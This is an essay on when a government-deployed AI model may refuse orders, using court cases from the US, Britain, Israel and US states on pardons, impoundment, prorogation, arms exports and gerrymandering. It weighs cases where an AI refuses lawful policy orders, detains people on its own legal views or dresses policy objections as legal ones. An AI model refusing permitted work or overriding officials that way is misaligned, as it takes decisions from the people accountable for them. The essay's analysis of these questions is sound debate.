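The subject of a decision is a poor guide to how an AI should respond, because almost every kind of decision in the table has some legal limit. The President can veto a bill for any reason, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let him cancel individual items of spending. An AI asked to draft a veto of a single paragraph in a bill should point out that ruling. The Senate can convict or acquit in an impeachment trial for its own reasons, but conviction takes two-thirds of the members present, so a clerk's AI that recorded a conviction on 60 votes out of 100 would be making a false record.

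### Three rows that look easy

The last three rows seem to call for a plain refusal, but each contains an exception that an AI could miss.

When Congress appropriates money, it usually expects the agency to spend it, though the agency may delay if, for example, a contractor isn't ready. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a President who wants to cancel the spending can ask Congress to agree and hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. In late August 2025 the Trump administration asked to cancel more than $4 billion of foreign aid that would expire on 30 September, so the money could lapse before the 45 days ran out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, considers this manoeuvre illegal. The Supreme Court did not hold that it was lawful, but let the administration keep the money frozen because the Act probably prevented the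 aid groups from suing.

An AI in the budget office could have counted the days in August and reported the problem. It should not have refused to draft the request, because the Act does not expressly forbid a late one. If an official stops the money, sends Congress nothing and cites no other authority, the AI has much the same grounds to refuse as it does for order (b), the instruction to stop payments that a statute requires.

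A court order binds the government until a judge lifts it, even if the order later turns out to be wrong. But it can be unclear what an order covers. On 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg told government lawyers from the bench that planes carrying Venezuelans to El Salvador must turn back. His written order, issued soon afterwards, did not repeat that instruction, and the planes flew on. The government later argued that only the written order counted. If an AI had been scheduling those flights, it should have treated the spoken instruction as binding until a lawyer got it clarified, because a plane can land and wait, whereas nobody could count on getting the men back from a Salvadoran prison. If a higher court suspends such an order, the same flight can become lawful within the hour, so the AI needs the court's current record.

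The federal statute that sets the date of congressional elections binds the President, but states have more freedom with their own elections. New York stopped a primary on the morning of 11 September 2001 and held it two weeks later. An AI in the election office that refused every postponement would have insisted that voting continue during the attacks. A 2022 federal statute also lets a state extend voting for President after an "extraordinary and catastrophic" event, but only if state law already provided for it. So the AI has to check which election is at stake, who gave the order and which statute that person relies on. A White House order to move a congressional election fails this check immediately.

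### Three tests of "never"

In 2019 the British government's lawyers argued that a court could never review a decision to suspend Parliament, and they asked the judges not to consider extreme examples. The UK Supreme Court (2019) replied that anyone who makes an absolute claim has to face what it implies. The claim that an AI may never refuse an order on policy grounds should also be tested against what it implies, including in extreme cases.

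The pardon is a good first example because few powers give their holder more freedom. The Constitution lets the President pardon offences against the United States, "except in Cases of Impeachment". A pardon cannot cover state crimes or crimes not yet committed, but within those limits the President does not have to give anyone a reason. Suppose a White House AI receives a message telling it to prepare a pardon as soon as a prisoner's brother has transferred $2 million to the President's company.

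Deciding whom to pardon is a policy choice, but selling a pardon is bribery, so an AI can refuse to help with the sale without claiming any say over who deserves mercy. Its refusal may matter more than usual because the courts can do so little afterwards. In Trump v. United States, the Supreme Court gave former Presidents absolute immunity for using their core powers, including the pardon power. It is therefore unclear how prosecutors could charge a President with selling a pardon, although they could still charge the brother.

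A second AI, in the prison where the man is held, should instead process the release once the President has signed the pardon, and report what it knows. The signed pardon is valid on its face, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether a bribe makes a pardon void. If the AI kept the man locked up because it suspected a bribe, it would be detaining him based on its own answer to an unsettled legal question.

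Other officials can sometimes stop a governor from granting clemency, as they did in Tennessee. In January 1979, while the FBI was investigating the sale of clemency in the state, Governor Ray Blanton granted clemency to 52 prisoners late one evening. Leaders of both parties feared that he would free more, so they swore in his elected successor, Lamar Alexander, three days early. They had the authority to do this, but they also needed to know what was happening, which is a reason for an AI to report a sale as well as decline to take part in it.

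The second case is harder for the proposed line. A statute lets a health secretary end a free vaccination programme, and the department's AI forecasts that ending it will cause 20,000 deaths over five years. The secretary accepts the forecast but wants to spend the money on hospitals, which the AI expects to save 18,000 lives. A model trained to refuse any order it expected to cause more than 10,000 deaths would refuse this one. It would also refuse an order to keep the programme and deny the hospitals the money, because thousands of people would die under either budget. The difference of 2,000 deaths could easily be within the forecast's error.

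People also disagree about which deaths count. Someone who believes that life begins at conception could describe lawful funding for an abortion clinic as a policy that kills thousands, and someone who disagrees could say the same of a law that closes the clinic. An AI that refused lawful orders because it thought they would cause deaths would have to take a side in this dispute. These are good reasons to make it advise and then comply.

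They lose their force if the secretary has no competing use for the money and gives no reason at all. Such an order would probably be illegal, since an American agency must explain its choices, and the AI should flag it. But a legislature doesn't have to give reasons. Suppose it orders an agency to cut off all food to a rebellious province, and the courts uphold the statute. The law of war and the ban on genocide might still forbid the order, in which case the AI can refuse on legal grounds. If a gap in the law left the order lawful, "never" would require the AI to help keep food out until the people starved.

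Few people would admire a human official who did that, and it is hard to see why a machine should have to. "Never" is therefore too strong, but the exception has to be narrow. It could cover orders that would themselves almost certainly kill large numbers of people without saving others, and that every serious side in politics would describe only as killing. The developer should publish the exception, and the agency should know about it before buying the model. The vaccination order falls outside this exception, so the decision stays with the secretary.

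The third case is an order that is lawful by itself but forms part of an unlawful plan. In the week before an election, an official asks a state's AI for the names of the staff who hold keys to the ballot warehouses, a change to the guards' shifts on election night, and a reservation for forty trucks. The state is allowed to do all of these. Together they could be preparations to seize the ballots or to move them out of a storm's path.

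Criminal law has a similar problem with suppliers. In United States v. Falcone (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat merchants as members of a bootlegging conspiracy merely for selling sugar and yeast to people who made illegal spirits. Three years later, in Direct Sales Co. v. United States, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold one small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month. Sugar has many innocent uses, whereas no ordinary practice could use that much morphine. The Court looked at the product, the quantity and how long the seller had supplied it.

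An AI can ask the same questions about its tasks. A request for forty trucks resembles the sugar if a hurricane is on the way, but it looks more like the morphine if the sky is clear and the official has just told the AI to leave the county clerks off the email. The AI should first ask what the trucks are for and report the combination of requests to the state's election lawyers. Once it knows the plan, it should refuse the remaining steps, even the lawful ones, because it would be refusing to help with a crime rather than overruling a decision about trucks. This works only if one system sees all three requests, so an official who sends them to three separate copies of the AI has a good chance of getting all three done.

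### Three possible rules

An agency could write its policy on refusals in at least three ways. A *subject list* would forbid the AI to refuse anything on certain topics, such as war, pardons, diplomacy and the budget. A *presumption of lawfulness* would treat every order as lawful unless it was manifestly illegal, as military courts do with orders to soldiers. A *policy ban*, which is the proposed line, would forbid refusals on policy grounds but guarantee the AI's freedom to give advice.

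| | Subject list | Presumption of lawfulness | Policy ban with free advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pardon sold for a bribe | Prepares it, because pardons are on the list | Refuses, because the message makes the bribe plain | Refuses, because bribery is not a policy |
| The end of the vaccination programme | Complies if budgets are on the list | Complies | Complies after presenting the forecast |
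| The trucks and the ballots | Complies if elections are on the list | Complies until the plan is plain | Asks and warns early, then refuses when sure enough |
| Who could misuse it | An official who relabels an order | An official with a friendly lawyer, or one who splits up a plan | A vendor or model that presents policy objections as legal ones |

The subject list is the easiest rule to write and test, since an engineer can check whether an order mentions a pardon. But it is the worst of the three, because it protects the sale of a pardon as fully as the pardon itself, and officials can gain its protection by relabelling their orders. The tests in Baker v. Carr do not support it, because they identify political questions, not political subjects.

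The presumption of lawfulness works well for the bribe. But it has the same weakness here as in military law, because a lawyer's memo describing the $2 million as an unrelated investment might keep the illegality from being manifest. The rule also doesn't cover what the AI should do when it has doubts about a decision that isn't manifestly illegal, and an AI that knows only when to refuse may say nothing in those cases.

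Letting the AI advise freely fills that gap, but the policy ban does not specify how certain the AI must be before it calls an order illegal, so it could disguise a policy objection as a legal one. Advice can also become pressure. If a model attaches forty pages of warnings to every cut and none to any increase, officials will learn that increases are less trouble to order.

An agency could combine the two better rules, using the policy ban to determine which reasons count and the presumption to determine how strong those reasons must be. It would then add the narrow exception for mass killing, which neither rule contains.

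Japan's Supreme Court has used versions of both the subject list and the presumption. In the Sunagawa case of 1959, it considered whether the security treaty with the United States violated Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. The court left the treaty to the cabinet, the legislature and the voters unless it was obviously unconstitutional, which is close to a presumption that only manifest illegality can overcome. A year later, when a politician challenged the dissolution of the lower house, the court declined to review it at all. So even a single court may not apply one rule to all political questions.

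### Britain: suspending Parliament and exporting aircraft parts

The table would look different in Britain, which has no single written constitution that divides powers between branches. British judges still draw a line much like the proposed one. In a 1982 tax case, Lord Diplock wrote that officials answer to Parliament for "efficiency and policy" and to the courts for the lawfulness of their actions.

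The 2019 case, usually called Miller, tested that division. On 28 August the Queen, advised by Prime Minister Boris Johnson, ordered Parliament prorogued, or suspended between sessions. Parliament would lose five of the eight weeks between its summer recess and 31 October, when Britain was due to leave the European Union. Gina Miller, a campaigner, asked the High Court in London to declare Johnson's advice unlawful. Three senior judges held that the decision was inherently political and that there was no legal standard for judging it. Scotland's appeal court reached the opposite conclusion in a parallel case.

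All eleven UK Supreme Court justices who heard the appeals ruled against Johnson. They held that courts can always decide the limits of a power, even though some uses of it within those limits are not for judges to review. They then set the standard that the High Court had not found, ruling that a prorogation is unlawful if it prevents Parliament from doing its constitutional work "without reasonable justification". An internal memo explained why the government wanted a new session but not why it needed five weeks to prepare one. Former Prime Minister John Major gave evidence that such preparation typically takes four to six days.

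The justices also rejected the argument that Johnson answered only to Parliament, since a suspended Parliament cannot hold anyone to account. Likewise, "leave it to the voters" is a weak reason for an AI to comply with an order that would stop the voters or their representatives from responding.

An AI drafting the prorogation order that August should have flagged it. Members of Parliament had already gone to court over a possible prorogation, and the AI could have noticed that the memo lacked an explanation. But it could hardly have refused to draft the order, because no court had yet stated the limit that Johnson crossed, and the High Court would soon rule that there was none.

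Parliament has since changed the rule for dissolution. Section 3 of the *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022* provides that no court may question a decision to dissolve Parliament, or even "the limits or extent" of the power to do so. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2022) presents this as a return to the position before 2011. The section does not cover prorogation, so British courts can still review a decision to suspend Parliament. It applies to courts and tribunals, so a civil servant who thought a dissolution exceeded the power could still say so, as could the civil servant's AI.

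British courts are more reluctant in matters of defence. In September 2024 the government suspended licences for exports that Israel might use in Gaza, because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war and that there was a clear risk such equipment would be used in serious violations. But it exempted most parts for the F-35 fighter. These go into a shared pool of spares that Israel can draw on as a customer, and ministers believed they could not cut Israel off without disrupting the whole international programme. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption.

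In the High Court, Males and Steyn (2025) rejected every ground of the challenge in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)*. They distinguished two kinds of restraint. A treaty does not become part of British law until Parliament enacts it, so judges generally have no jurisdiction to decide whether ministers have broken one. Judges can rule on national security cases that do not depend on such a treaty, but they give great weight to the minister's assessment. Males and Steyn concluded that the "acutely sensitive and political issue" of leaving the F-35 programme belonged to ministers who answer to Parliament. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2025 (*The King on the application of Al-Haq*, press summary, 2025).

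An AI in the export office could have got this wrong in either direction. The government's criteria, published in a ministerial statement, say it will "not grant a licence" where there is a clear risk of a serious violation, and the government had found such a risk. A model that read only that sentence would have refused a licence that the courts left in place. The same statement allowed exceptions for specific measures announced to Parliament, and the minister had announced this measure there.

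The AI would make the opposite mistake if it recorded that the exports comply with the Geneva Conventions. Males and Steyn did not decide that, and Britain's treaties still bind it internationally even where its own judges will not enforce them. The AI should process the licence and tell ministers that the treaty question remains open. The exports also resemble the forty trucks, because a lawful shipment may contribute to an unlawful act later. Here, though, the responsible ministers knew the risk, disclosed it and gave their reasons to Parliament, so the AI would have nothing hidden to report.

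This row would differ for the United States, where the Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", although judges enforce only some of them directly. Treaties therefore belong in an American AI's definition of legality, whereas a British AI would have to record what domestic law permits separately from the country's international commitments.

### Israel: courts that hear almost everything

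Israel's courts have gone furthest in the other direction. Since 1948, Israeli defence ministers had let full-time students at religious colleges defer military service, often permanently in practice. Three reservists complained that they had to serve longer as a result. In *Major (Res.) Yehuda Ressler v. Minister of Defence* (1988), the Supreme Court of Israel split justiciability into a normative question, whether any legal standard exists for deciding the dispute, and an institutional question, whether a court is the right body to apply it.

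Justice Aharon Barak thought there was practically always a legal standard for judging an official decision. In his view there is no "legal vacuum", because the law either permits or forbids everything that a government does. He accepted the objection that a court is the wrong body to decide only in special cases, where a ruling would damage public confidence in judges more than declining to rule would damage confidence in the law. Court President Meir Shamgar was more cautious and did not want every government activity to end up in court.

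The judges agreed to hear the reservists' case but ruled against them, holding that the minister could take religious considerations into account as long as security did not suffer substantially. A court can therefore hear a political dispute and still leave the policy in place. The same court sometimes declines to hear such disputes. In 1993 it dismissed a general challenge to the government's settlement policy but left room for concrete disputes.

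Israeli judges can also overturn a decision because it is extremely unreasonable, which moves the boundary between law and policy. In July 2023 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed an amendment barring courts from reviewing the reasonableness of decisions by the government, the prime minister or other ministers. On 1 January 2024, eight of the fifteen justices declared the amendment void. In the lead opinion in *Movement for Quality Government in Israel v. The Knesset*, Hayut (2024) traces the test to an English rule against decisions that no reasonable authority could make.

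If unreasonable decisions are illegal, an AI limited to questions of legality could object whenever it thinks a minister has weighed the considerations badly. It could refuse the vaccination order by calling it illegal, and would then be exercising a power that belongs to judges. The sensible reading is that the AI should warn an Israeli minister when a court might find a decision unreasonable, and leave that finding to the court.

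### American states: the same map, different answers

The table can vary within one country. Since Rucho closed the federal courts to claims of partisan gerrymandering, challengers have relied on state constitutions, and state courts have disagreed about whether they can decide such claims. Pennsylvania's highest court had already struck down a congressional map in 2018 under a clause requiring elections to be "free and equal". In September 2025, South Carolina's highest court unanimously held that its state constitution gives judges no standard for deciding these claims. Chief Justice John Kittredge agreed with the result but thought a future case might supply a standard.

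North Carolina's Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether judges can decide partisan gerrymandering claims. In February 2022 it held that extreme partisan maps violated the state constitution. Voters changed the court's partisan majority that November, and in April 2023 the new majority held, under the same constitutional text, that judges could not decide such claims.

An AI asked to draw an electoral map that wins one party as many seats as possible should therefore respond differently depending on the state. In Pennsylvania, it should warn the legislature that the courts may strike the map down, and refuse if a court has already forbidden that map. In South Carolina, it can describe the harm to the other party's voters but has no ruling to rely on. In North Carolina, a model trained in 2022 and still in use in the summer of 2023 would have given legislators a warning based on overruled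 law.

### One model for many governments

A developer may sell the same model to the American, British and Israeli governments and to several American states. The developer cannot train one table of decisions into that model, because the entries differ by place and change faster than developers retrain. Israel's rule on reasonableness changed twice in just over five months. In Miller, the High Court ruled that no standard existed, and thirteen days later the Supreme Court ruled that Johnson had broken one.

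The table should therefore be a dated document that each government supplies and its lawyers keep current. The model has to consult the table of the government it is working for before it treats an order as illegal. Training can provide the parts that do not vary much, such as the habit of reporting doubts, the distinction between a power and its limits, and a short list of refusals that hold everywhere. That list should include refusing to deliberately kill civilians, because the law of war forbids every state from doing so.

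A legislature, or a legal office that does not answer to the ministry giving the orders, is a better author of the document than the ministry itself. A ministry that wrote its own table could mark every row "not reviewable, comply" and get the same obedience that the subject list would produce. Parliament at least passed its restriction on dissolution cases openly, after a debate, and opponents could vote against it.

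Governments also work together. Factories in Britain make parts for F-35s that workers assemble in the United States, Italy and Japan, and copies of one model might handle the paperwork at each stage. Each copy should apply the law of the government it serves. If the British government's copy refused a shipment because of an American statute, or warned the American government about a British licence, a foreign government's rules would control a British decision through the software.

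None of this helps where the law no longer restrains the government. A ruler who controls both the legislature and the courts can make it lawful to cancel an election, and an AI following a table drawn up by that government would comply. The developer could make the AI refuse everywhere to help cancel an election, but then it would also refuse to help a democracy postpone one after an earthquake. A better safeguard is for the developer to decide beforehand whether to sell to that government at all, though it has no such choice if anyone can download the model.
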